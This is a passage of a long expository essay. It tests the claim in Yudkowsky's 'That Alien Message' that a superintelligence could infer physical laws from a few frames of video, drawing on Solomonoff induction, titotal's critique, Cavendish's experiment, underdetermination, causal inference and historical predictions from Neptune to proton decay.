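The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places. Two groups of coin tosses would differ in about 16 places, and would match this closely only about once in 950 tries, so the message is highly redundant. After five hours, people notice that the message began to roughly repeat itself at the 16,385th bit, after exactly 512 groups. That suggests a grid 512 columns wide, and everybody thinks of a picture. Each group of 32 bits divides naturally into four blocks of eight, which could represent four colours.

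But neighbours in a row are more alike than neighbours in a column. In a flat picture on an even grid, similarity should depend only on distance, so the simple picture hypothesis fails. The stars stop flickering after a month and a half, when the grid has 256 rows and the message has 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value based on its neighbours. To guard against theories that fit only because they were tailored to the data, people show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the message and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students keep coming up with the same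 two theories.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits make clear that it could show the same objects, slightly moved, in the 3+2-dimensional space, and that it looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. Physicists start writing equations of motion. Two grids can show only how fast things move, so the physicists have to revise their equations heavily when the third shows how those speeds change. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected. By then humanity has worked out most of the physics of another universe, nearly all of it from the first three grids, which hold about 1.5 megabytes.

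A story cannot show that this would work, because its author decides that the puzzle has a solution. Some readers also objected that the characters bring their experience of the world and centuries of physics to the grids. Yudkowsky thinks they would have found the hypotheses through mathematics anyway. In his view, minds that had never seen a solid scene projected onto a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces and projections, just as Riemann worked out curved geometry before Einstein had a use for it. Einstein made a similar claim in his Oxford lecture, that we find the equations by thought and use experience to choose among them. Yudkowsky adds that choosing takes very little experience.

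### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* then turns to our own universe. Yudkowsky imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", a reasoner far beyond any human that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, connected to a webcam. He writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would already be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps still favoring Newtonian mechanics. He adds that it might think of general relativity from the first frame, if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

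People tend to remember a bolder claim, that the superintelligence would work out the laws of physics from a single frame. What Yudkowsky wrote is weaker, and the arithmetic of three frames shows why the difference matters. If the apple is at heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ in frames a time *t* apart, its acceleration is

a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / t²

so three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration at all. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second and has 480 rows of pixels covering one metre, gravity makes the expression in brackets about five pixels, which is easy to see. But Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same heights to far better than a pixel. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the apple's fall cannot favour either. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore that the superintelligence would have thought of both theories and would take both seriously, which a computational physicist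 has since disputed at length.

### What one bit can do

Yudkowsky agrees with people who have told him that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He says the limit is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

The word "expected" is important. Suppose every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a combined probability of *p*. If a 1 arrives, it eliminates the others, whose probability is 1 − *p*. If a 0 arrives, it eliminates *p*. The average eliminated is

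p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest, at one half, when *p* is one half. A surprising bit can do much better than that. If *p* is 1% and a 1 arrives anyway, 99% of the probability goes at once, but this happens so rarely that the average is only about 2%.

If each bit eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, 30 bits are enough to reduce a billion equally likely hypotheses to one. A reasoner who eliminates only a quarter with each bit needs 72. Yudkowsky adds that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with across the worlds we consider possible. He accepts these limits but thinks people too quickly conclude that because there is a bound, it must be modest. He points out that the power of a supernova is also bounded, though it is enormous.

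### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for what the data allow is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* (Yudkowsky, 2015) presents the method as the ideal way to answer questions such as what a robot's webcam will show next, given three years of its video and infinite computing power.

1. Write the data as a string of bits.
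2. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the string.
3. Give a program that is L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. (This is the chance of hitting on that program by tossing a coin for each bit.)
4. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the data.
5. Predict the next bit by adding up the weights of the surviving programs that print a 1 and those that print a 0.

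*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. A Python program that prints zeros for ever takes two short lines. One that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever needs a counter, which makes it about 40 characters longer. At eight bits a character, the longer program gets 2³²⁰ times less weight, so the method assigns a high probability to another zero. The theory that gravity follows Newton's law only until next Tuesday also gets less weight than Newton's law alone, because its program must include the date.

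So Solomonoff induction supplies the prior that Bayes' rule leaves open. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend it as a formal account of inductive reasoning in general. It also comes with a strong guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves in a few lines for any weighted mixture of hypotheses. Let P be the probability that one hypothesis, L bits long, gives to all the data so far, and let M be the probability that the whole mixture gives them. M is a sum that includes 2⁻ᴸ × P, so it cannot be smaller than that. Taking logarithms,

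−log₂ M ≤ −log₂ P + L

The left side measures, in bits, how badly the mixture has predicted the data, and −log₂ P does the same for the single hypothesis. The mixture's total is never more than L bits higher, however long the data run. A reasoner who uses this mixture without knowing the theory therefore does worse than one who knew it from the start by at most the theory's length in bits.

Nobody can run this procedure, because step 4 can't be finished. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proof that no computer program can eventually learn to predict every computable pattern. Given any prediction program, a computer can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, a bit to which the program assigns a probability of no more than 50%. The sequence is a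 computable pattern, but the program never learns to predict it.

Considering only short programs makes the method computable but still impractical. There are 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible strings one kilobyte long, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. One reader of Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) objected that even a computer made of the entire universe could not run a useful cut-down version. Yudkowsky uses the method to argue that the limit on what can be extracted from data is very far above anything people do, and he has not proposed running it.

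### Counting the bits in a frame

The webcam claim looks much less strange when we compare the length of a theory with the size of a picture. One defender of the claim guessed that general relativity would fit into a program of less than a kilobyte. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 × 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up 900 kilobytes, more than 900 times as much. Another defender thought a simulation of relativistic bodies would probably take fewer than 500 lines of Python. A program of 500 lines might take up 20 kilobytes, about a forty-fifth of the frame.

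The limits Yudkowsky acknowledges reduce these numbers. Neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, and if the frame compresses to a tenth of its size, the margin falls from 900 to 90. More seriously, a program that reproduces the frame needs more than the law of gravity. It also needs an apple, a light source, a camera and a description of how the apple ends up as pixels in the camera. Commenters call this last part the bridge rules, and one suggested allowing a megabyte for it, which is 8.4 million bits, more than the whole frame. A few seconds of video might contain enough data to justify the longer program, but Solomonoff induction penalises length equally in laws and bridge rules, so it might favour a more complicated law that makes the camera easier to describe.

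The data can also have a short explanation that nobody could find. If someone encrypts a million zeros with a strong cipher, the resulting file looks like noise to anyone without the key, yet a short program containing the cipher and the key reproduces it exactly. Physical laws are presumably easier to find than such a key, since people have found some of them. Still, the count of bits shows only that the amount of data need not be the obstacle, not that the bits contain information about gravity or that any feasible search could get from them to the theory.

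### Light, shadow and the existence of apples

Some of the better defences start with how much a video of a falling apple contains besides the fall. The shading in a single frame indicates a round object with a bright light high above it. Lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves faint coloured fringes at edges. From these fringes, a reasoner might infer that the three colour channels all measure the same kind of thing. Water drops on the apple's skin refract the light behind them. One commenter proposed a route from such clues to Maxwell's equations, then to the Lorentz transformation, and then to relativity.

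The later steps of that route are sound. Symmetry arguments leave only the constant K to find, and Maxwell's equations contain the speed of light, which determines K. The first step is doubtful, because a webcam records brightness in three broad colour bands and does not measure electric or magnetic fields. The route also leads first to special relativity, which does not describe gravity.

Other commenters argued that the existence of the apple is evidence. Matter made of charged particles that obeyed only nineteenth-century physics would collapse, because electrons would radiate away their energy and fall into the nuclei. A superintelligence could ask which simple laws allow stable matter, chemistry and someone who can build a webcam, and it could probably rule out a purely Newtonian world. This seems the most promising defence, because it relies on the existence of a picture, however blurred.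 But it supports quantum mechanics more directly than general relativity, and it requires the superintelligence to work out what kinds of things each set of laws would produce, which may be far harder than writing the laws down.

### Simplicity depends on the language

All these arguments rely on the length of a program, which depends on the programming language. Neth points out that "zeros forever" is a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones" in some languages and a longer one in others, depending on which operations the designer made basic. A reasoner using a language of the second kind would see ten zeros and expect a one next. Neth sees no principled reason within the theory to prefer languages of the first kind.

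The same problem affects the comparison between Newton and Einstein. If general relativity's program is ten bits longer than Newton's, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and a careful reasoner would keep it in mind. If it is 100 bits longer, it starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight, and "under direct consideration" seems an exaggeration. One commenter argued that it might not be longer. Einstein's equation is very compact for anyone fluent in curved geometry, and Newton's law looks simpler partly because people take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols that specify it. The critics reply that Newton's theory takes far less code to simulate. Both sides can be right because they are measuring program length in different languages.

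Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that a program in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length, so the two measures of simplicity never differ by more than that length, and with enough data the predictions converge. This is a good answer for long runs of data, but the translator may well be longer than the 8,192 bits allotted to general relativity. Converging predictions also don't guarantee agreement about theories. Newton's and Einstein's theories make the same predictions about webcam apples, so two reasoners with different languages could watch apples fall forever and still disagree about which theory is more probable. Neth adds that the computable approximations to Solomonoff induction do not always converge, so its defenders must give up either guaranteed agreement or a method that people can use.

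### How much evidence Einstein had

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky also applied this way of counting to the history of physics. In 1919 Arthur Eddington organised two expeditions to check whether the Sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts. When Einstein was asked what he would do if the result went against him, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that this reply was less foolhardy than it sounds.

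Suppose there are 100 million possible theories. Singling out the right one takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that a false theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing sounds severe, but about 100 false theories would pass it. On this view most of the evidence goes into finding the theory that is worth testing, and relatively little into confirming it. If general relativity took 29.3 bits to find, it would be a strange coincidence for Einstein to have had 29.5, just enough to make the theory slightly more likely than not. With 40 bits, the odds in its favour would already have been about 1,700 to 1. (These figures are far below 8,192 because they are only illustrative, and because Einstein was choosing among theories compatible with the physics he knew, not among all possible programs.)

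A commenter objected that most theorists believe in their theories and most are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* (2008) concedes that history remembers the winners but holds that luck cannot explain someone who won several times. That is a fair reply, though Einstein also had failures, such as the semivectors. As a defence of his confidence, the argument has a further problem, because it infers that he had plenty of evidence from the fact that he picked the correct theory. We can make that inference now, but Einstein could not in 1919, when the theory's correctness was the point at issue.

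According to *Einstein's Speed*, Einstein had almost no unexplained observations of gravity to work with, so he studied the other laws of physics, asked what they had in common and looked for a law of gravity of the same kind. Yudkowsky counts this as induction, with the known laws as the data. He imagines another Earth where physicists kept patching Newton's theory as each new anomaly came in, from Mercury's orbit to clocks in aeroplanes, and found Einstein's equations only at the end. Those physicists would insist, wrongly, that nobody could have reached the equations with less evidence.

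Yudkowsky's essay originally claimed that Einstein had completed years of armchair reasoning without any mistake that needed further evidence to correct it, and had used Mercury only as a final check. A commenter pointed out that Einstein abandoned the right approach between 1913 and 1915, and returned to it partly because his replacement theory predicted only half the observed anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The correction counts against the idea that Einstein could do without observations, but much less against the case for existing data, because Leverrier had published the anomaly in 1859.

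## The case that the data must come from the right experiment

Leverrier could find the anomaly in Mercury's orbit because astronomers had been measuring the planet through telescopes for generations. A webcam video of a falling apple contains no comparable measurements. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued that no amount of intelligence could derive the laws of gravity from such a video. On this view, observations have to be "fit for purpose", meaning that somebody has to isolate the variable of interest from everything else that affects the outcome, and the instrument has to match the scale of the effect.

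titotal takes the webcam claim to be that three frames of an apple would give Newton's law of gravitation a high probability, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decent one. That is stronger than the wording requires, since Yudkowsky wrote only that relativity would be "under direct consideration". titotal mentions a weaker reading, on which the superintelligence merely comes up with the equations, as mathematicians play with geometries in 57 dimensions, but sets it aside because a phrase like "dominant hypothesis" suggests deduction.

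Most of the objections don't affect the weaker reading, since nobody needs a video to write down an equation. But the weaker reading may claim very little. A reasoner using Solomonoff induction has every computable theory on its list before the first frame arrives. If "under direct consideration" only means being on the list, the video of the apple adds nothing. It matters only if its frames make relativity more probable relative to its rivals, and the objections cast doubt on whether they do.

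titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image shift more than points near the edge, and markings disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A reasoner could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space. After the third frame the returns diminish quickly, because once twenty frames have shown steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

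### Two apples and a breeze

In Newton's theory every mass attracts every other, so two apples falling side by side should also pull on each other. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

a = F / m ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared

In ten seconds each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres, or roughly a dozen times the width of a hydrogen atom. Alone in empty space, the two would take about 30 hours to meet. (titotal gives one atom's width and five days, apparently because the step from force to acceleration leaves out the division by the apple's mass.)

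Even after the correction, the webcam couldn't detect the apples' pull on each other. At 480 rows to the metre, a pixel covers about two millimetres, and 1.3 nanometres is less than a millionth of that. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the pull between the apples. The video shows two objects accelerating downwards at the same rate and not towards each other. As titotal points out, this looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravity to somebody who doesn't know about the Earth.

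Averaging over a huge number of videos would cancel out random gusts, but not errors that repeat in every video. Two apples close together change the flow of air around them, and the air might push them together every time. That steady push would look just like gravity, so somebody has to remove the air or keep it still.

### Cavendish's apparatus

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between lead weights in 1797 and 1798, using a method devised by the geologist John Michell, who died before he could try it. Cavendish's *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* describes a six-foot wooden arm hanging level from a thin wire, with a two-inch lead ball at each end. He brought a large lead weight close to each ball, on opposite sides, so that both pulls turned the arm the same way. According to *June 1798* (2008), a short history by the American Physical Society, each weight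 was twelve inches across and weighed 350 pounds. Because the wire supports the arm and the balls, the Earth's gravity does not resist their sideways movement. The only resistance comes from twisting the wire, and a thin wire twists easily.

The pull on the balls was at most one fifty-millionth of their weight. titotal gives a similar figure, 50 millionths of a degree, for the angle the rod turned, but that angle is far too small. In Cavendish's first trials the end of the arm moved about 0.7 inches (18 millimetres), or about one degree. The balls touched the sides of their case, so he decided the wire was not stiff enough.

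This mistake matters more than the one about the apples. An 18-millimetre movement spans about nine pixels on the webcam, so an ordinary webcam could record the effect of gravity between lead balls if somebody built the apparatus and pointed the camera at it.

Cavendish put much of his work into isolating the weights' gravity from other forces on the arm. If one side of the case around the arm was warmer than the other, air rose there and sank on the cooler side, and the current pushed the arm. So he kept the room shut, watched the arm from outside through a telescope, and moved the weights with a cord and pulley. When he took the weights off and moved only the iron rods that had held them, the arm shifted by more than the rods' gravity could explain. He suspected magnetism and replaced the iron rods with copper ones.

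Cavendish concluded that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water, close to the modern figure of 5.52. According to APS, a committee of the Royal Society had earlier measured how far a large mountain in Scotland pulled a plumb line out of the vertical and got a density of about 4.5, but Cavendish thought some of the committee's assumptions were unfounded. The committee had to estimate the weight of the rock inside the mountain, whereas Cavendish could weigh his lead on a scale.

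### When two theories predict the same pixels

The general point follows from Bayes' rule, under which data D change the odds between theories T₁ and T₂ only through the likelihood ratio, P(D|T₁) / P(D|T₂). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states that likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence". If both theories give D the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the theories agree about every frame the camera could record, each frame multiplies the odds by 1, so even a million frames would not change them.

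For Newton and Einstein the agreement is very nearly exact. Three frames at 30 per second span a fifteenth of a second. In that time an apple released from rest falls about 2 centimetres and reaches 0.65 metres per second. Relativistic corrections are of order v²/c², here about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so they shift the apple by roughly 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. (Gravitational-wave detectors can register changes about that small, but they do it with lasers in vacuum tubes kilometres long.)

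The ratio is therefore not exactly 1, and averaging many webcam clips can in principle reveal differences smaller than a pixel. But suppose each three-frame clip fixes the apple's height to within a millimetre, with purely random errors. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of clips, so reaching 10⁻¹⁹ metres takes about 10³² clips. Filming them one after another would take more than ten trillion times the age of the universe. The observations that separated the two theories came from telescopes. One example is the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which exceeds the prediction of Newton's theory by 43 arcseconds a century, not the 38 that titotal gives.

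Similarly, titotal notes that a picture of a blade of grass reveals neither its weight nor its stiffness. How far the blade bends depends on both, so a heavy, stiff blade can have the same shape as a light, floppy one.

Newton's theory also has rivals much simpler than Einstein's. Perhaps the ground pushes or pulls everything with a constant force, or objects just naturally accelerate. Perhaps the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Nothing in a small enough region could rule that last one out, because, as *what is equivalence principle* (2020) explains, local measurements cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. (This is a point for Yudkowsky as well. Einstein built general relativity on that very ambiguity, and a superintelligence that noticed it would have made a good start.)

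Unlike these rivals, Newton's theory requires an enormous unseen body. titotal estimates that it would have to be 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times further away. One commenter replied that any sensible reasoner would expect the world to extend beyond the edge of the picture. That seems right, but the frames still don't show that the pull weakens with distance. Over a one-metre fall, the apple's position under an inverse-square pull would differ from its position under a constant pull by about 50 nanometres.

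Only the prior separates such theories. Yudkowsky trusts a prior based on simplicity to keep the true laws among the serious candidates, even with very little data. But titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for the simpler explanation, would favour the spaceship or the constant force over a gigantic hidden mass.

### Underdetermination and the appeal to simplicity

Philosophers have argued about underdetermination since the French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote about it in 1906. Duhem held that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, because any prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that something is wrong but not what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells Duhem's example, Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in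 water. Light should travel faster in water if it consists of particles, as Newton thought, and slower if it is a wave. Foucault found that it travels slower. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory, since a physicist could keep it and change the other assumptions, and he added that light might be something nobody had yet imagined. He was right to be careful, because quantum theory later gave light some properties of both particles and waves.

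Duhem's argument is also awkward for people who trust experiments, because even a well-designed experiment tests many assumptions together. Cavendish tested some of these assumptions separately when he checked for draughts and magnetism.

In 1951 Quine went further, applying this idea to everything people believe. He argued that we can keep any belief "come what may" if we change enough of the others, if necessary by claiming that we hallucinated the evidence against it. *Underdetermination in Science* points out that Quine was willing to revise even the rules of logic, whereas Duhem had other scientific hypotheses in mind. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that Quine had shown only that people could keep a belief in this way, not that it would be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reply too hasty, because for Quine our standards of what is reasonable are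 also open to revision.

No experiment can distinguish between two theories that make the same predictions about every possible observation. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so nobody could ever measure the drift. Experiments help when theories make different predictions about something nobody has measured yet. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists have repeatedly been in that position. For example, the early evidence for Newton's mechanics also supported the theory that later replaced it, which nobody had thought of yet. This history suggests that a better reasoner could have thought of the later theory much sooner, but also that the evidence of the time would not have favored it over Newton's.

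The usual reply is that simplicity can decide between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Anyone can invent hypotheses that fit all the data perfectly, and an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that only their low prior probability counts against them. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin add that two theories with the same predictions can differ in how well supported they are, because one may follow from a broader theory that has evidence of its own. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, also rejects the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory, which he thinks depends on "an impoverished account of induction". Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, instead treats such choices as showing what scientists value in a theory, which is a weaker claim than that simpler theories tend to be true.

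These replies work fairly well for mature theories, which have a great deal of evidence to connect. They work much less well for a reasoner with three frames, because the simplest theory that fits narrow data can be wrong. The simplest theory of the apple's fall is that things accelerate downwards at a fixed rate, which is false as a general law. Einstein's theory is the simple choice only for someone who must also account for Maxwell's equations and the fact that all bodies fall alike.

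titotal demonstrates this with a trick. The pictures of an apple and of grass in the post are computer-generated, and neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's. A reasoner who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about what produced them.

### What setting a variable adds

Even when an effect is large and easy to measure, observation can fail to show what causes it. Children who play violent video games might also be more aggressive in the playground, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a survey of 100 children found this (the numbers are invented):

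| | Aggressive | Not aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Plays violent games | 40 | 10 |
| Does not play them | 10 | 40 |

Call playing the games X and being aggressive Y. Here are two theories:

- X causes Y. Half of the children play, for unrelated reasons. Playing makes 80% of them aggressive, compared with 20% of the others.
- Y causes X. Half of the children are aggressive to begin with. Of these, 80% take up the games, compared with 20% of the others.

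Both theories predict exactly this table, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 after a survey of a million children. A theory in which a third factor, such as bullying, causes both can also fit the table.

Now suppose a researcher sets X, by tossing a coin for each child to decide who gets the games. If X causes Y, about 80% of the children who get them will be aggressive. If Y causes X, the figure will be about 50%, the same as for children in general, because the coin has replaced aggression as the reason for playing. Each aggressive child in this group therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "X causes Y" by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each calm child multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If eight of the first ten are aggressive, the likelihood ratio is

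1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9

and if 24 of the first 30 are, it is over 300. Thirty children in the experiment do what a million in the survey could not.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X) for setting X, to distinguish it from observing X. P(Y|X) is 80% under all three theories, but P(Y|do(X)) is 80% if the games cause aggression and 50% if aggression causes the gaming or bullying causes both. The researcher would have to set Y to tell the last two theories apart.

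All this assumes that whatever sets X affects Y only through X. Cavendish's iron rods may have violated that assumption. He moved the lead weights to change the gravitational pull on the balls, but the rods moved with them, so he may have been changing a magnetic pull as well.

Observation alone can sometimes show which way a causal arrow points, given at least three variables. Suppose somebody keeps a record of a lawn for 100 days. It rains on 50 of them, a sprinkler runs on 50, and both happen on 25, so rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. The grass is wet on the 75 days with either. Could the wet grass be causing the rain and the sprinkler? If it were, the two would tend to occur on the same days, and they don't. They do become related if we look only at the wet days, since whenever the grass was wet and the sprinkler was off, it had rained. When two unrelated things become related in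 this way once we hold a third fixed, the third is normally an effect of both. (The exceptions involve influences that happen to cancel exactly.)

The analysts in *That Alien Message* search for patterns of this kind in the message, whose four million bits give them plenty of variables to compare. So Yudkowsky doesn't assume that a reasoner without experiments can learn only correlations. But the method can only find relationships between things that vary in the data. In a clip of a falling apple, neither the mass of the Earth nor the distance to its centre changes enough to be detectable.

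Sometimes nature or accident provides the variation, as the arrangement of London's water supply did for John Snow. The solar system does this for gravity, because the planets orbit at different distances from the Sun. A planet in a circular orbit of radius r and period T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Johannes Kepler had found that T² is proportional to r³. Substituting r³ for T² makes the acceleration proportional to 1/r², which is the inverse-square law Newton published in 1687, more than a century before Cavendish's experiment with lead balls. titotal allows for this by making an exception for a video with astronomical data in the background, which is a large exception because the law itself could come from watching the sky.

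Astronomers could not work out how heavy the Earth is by watching the planets, however. An orbit depends on the central body's mass only through the product G × M. If every mass were twice as large and G half as large, every planet and moon would move exactly as it does now, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is 1 for any record of their orbits, however long. Newton guessed, partly from the density of rocks and of material in mines, that the Earth was five or six times as dense as water. Measurements at the Scottish mountain later gave a figure of 4.5, and an experiment with lead weights of known mass was needed to show that Newton's guess was closer.

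## What history shows about theories made before their tests

Newton guessed the Earth's density well, but we can't tell from one success how often such guesses succeed. Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about that frequency, and the history of science provides some evidence on it. The most useful cases are pairs in which the same kind of reasoning worked once and failed once.

### Neptune and Vulcan

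When Leverrier began studying Uranus's orbit in 1845, he had observations of the planet going back to 1690, when an English astronomer had recorded it as a star. He assumed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course and calculated that planet's mass and orbit from the deviations. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched for it from the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune the same night, less than one degree from the position Leverrier had predicted and about 12 degrees from Adams's prediction. A degree is about twice the width of the full Moon.

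Leverrier predicted Neptune's direction correctly but got much of the rest wrong. He put its average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is 30, and its mass at about twice the true value. These errors partly cancelled, because a heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one closer in.

Neptune is also a good example of data containing more than people extracted from them. It had been in the records for half a century before it was recognized as a planet. In May 1795 an observer in Paris noted its position twice, two days apart, but took it for a star and assumed the difference between the two positions was a mistake.

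In 1859 Leverrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun, and the pull of the known planets could not account for 38 arcseconds a century of that movement. He proposed that a planet, or a group of small bodies, orbited inside Mercury's path. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, soon reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Leverrier questioned him, believed him and named the planet Vulcan, although by his own estimate it had about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to explain the anomaly. Two astronomers reported seeing a similar object during the eclipse of 1878. Photographs of later eclipses showed only known stars, and Vulcan does not exist.

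Some astronomers tried changing the law of gravity instead. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would turn at the right rate if gravity weakened with the 2.00000016 power of distance rather than the square. But the Moon completes more than three times as many orbits as Mercury in the same time, so under Hall's law its orbit would turn by about 140 extra arcseconds per century. By 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out. Astronomers could refute Hall's proposal with existing data, even though nobody had yet thought of the right one.

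Astronomers have also inferred other unseen bodies. In 1844 Friedrich Bessel concluded from a wobble in the star Sirius that it had a dark companion, and a telescope maker saw the companion in 1862. Percival Lowell calculated the position of a ninth planet from small remaining discrepancies in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from that position. This apparent success was a coincidence. Pluto has about 0.2% of the Earth's mass, while Lowell's planet needed several times the Earth's, and the discrepancies disappeared once measurements from the Voyager 2 probe gave a better mass for Neptune.

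The method has therefore succeeded twice and failed twice, and four cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The cases do show that a very able reasoner could not tell from the deviations alone whether to add a planet or change the law of gravity. Physicists face a similar choice with galaxies, which rotate faster than their visible matter can explain. Most physicists infer unseen matter, and a minority would change the law of gravity.

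### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in November 1915, using observations that other people had made. By then astronomers had revised the anomaly to about 43 arcseconds a century. In general relativity, the closest point of an orbit advances on each circuit by an extra angle of

Δφ = 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is the planet's average distance (57.9 million kilometres for Mercury) and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is (0.206). For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres, so the formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43.

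Astronomers already knew every number in Einstein's formula for the shift in Mercury's orbit, and he could not adjust any of them. The match with observation was therefore strong evidence, even though the data were old. Leverrier, by contrast, could have chosen a mass and distance for Vulcan to fit almost any anomaly.

Its strength is possible to estimate. Einstein took the observed value to be 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. Suppose that a wrong theory was equally likely to give any value from 0 to 100. It would land in the observed range one time in ten, so the match multiplies the odds on Einstein's theory by 10. However, he had already dropped a theory that gave 18 arcseconds, and somebody who tries two wrong theories has a 19% chance that at least one will fit. That brings the ratio down to about 5. (Modern measurements agree with the formula to better than one part in a thousand, which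 is much harder to put down to luck.)

### The positron and the monopole

In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that was consistent with both quantum mechanics and special relativity. In relativity, the energy *E* of a particle of mass *m* and momentum *p* satisfies

E² = (pc)² + (mc²)²

Since a square has two roots, the energy *E* can be positive or negative. Physicists before quantum mechanics could ignore the negative root, because energy changed continuously and no particle could cross the gap between positive and negative energies. In quantum mechanics an electron can jump that gap, so every electron should fall into a negative-energy state. Dirac proposed that other electrons already fill those states. If one of these electrons is missing, the hole behaves like a particle with positive charge.

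Dirac first thought the holes were protons, the only positive particles then known. Robert Oppenheimer objected that an electron could then fall into a proton and vanish, which would destroy hydrogen atoms almost at once. Hermann Weyl showed that the holes must have the same mass as the electron, whereas the proton is 1,836 times as heavy. In 1931 Dirac accepted this and predicted a new particle. Carl Anderson found it, the positron, in August 1932 while photographing cosmic rays. He had not been looking for Dirac's particle.

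This is probably the best case for the power of thought in twentieth-century physics. Mathematics led Dirac to a kind of matter nobody had suspected, and the facts that corrected his first interpretation were already known. But his 1931 paper also contained another prediction. He showed that if a magnetic monopole (an isolated north or south pole) existed anywhere, it would explain why electric charge comes in whole-number multiples of a basic unit. He wrote that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it". People have looked for monopoles ever since without finding one. They may exist and be rare or very heavy, but a reader in 1931 had little basis for trusting one prediction more than the other.

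### Proton decay and the missing superpartners

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that treated the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as aspects of one force. Physicists call it SU(5), after its symmetry group. It was economical, and it explained why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly. It also implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most a few times 10³¹ years in the simplest version.

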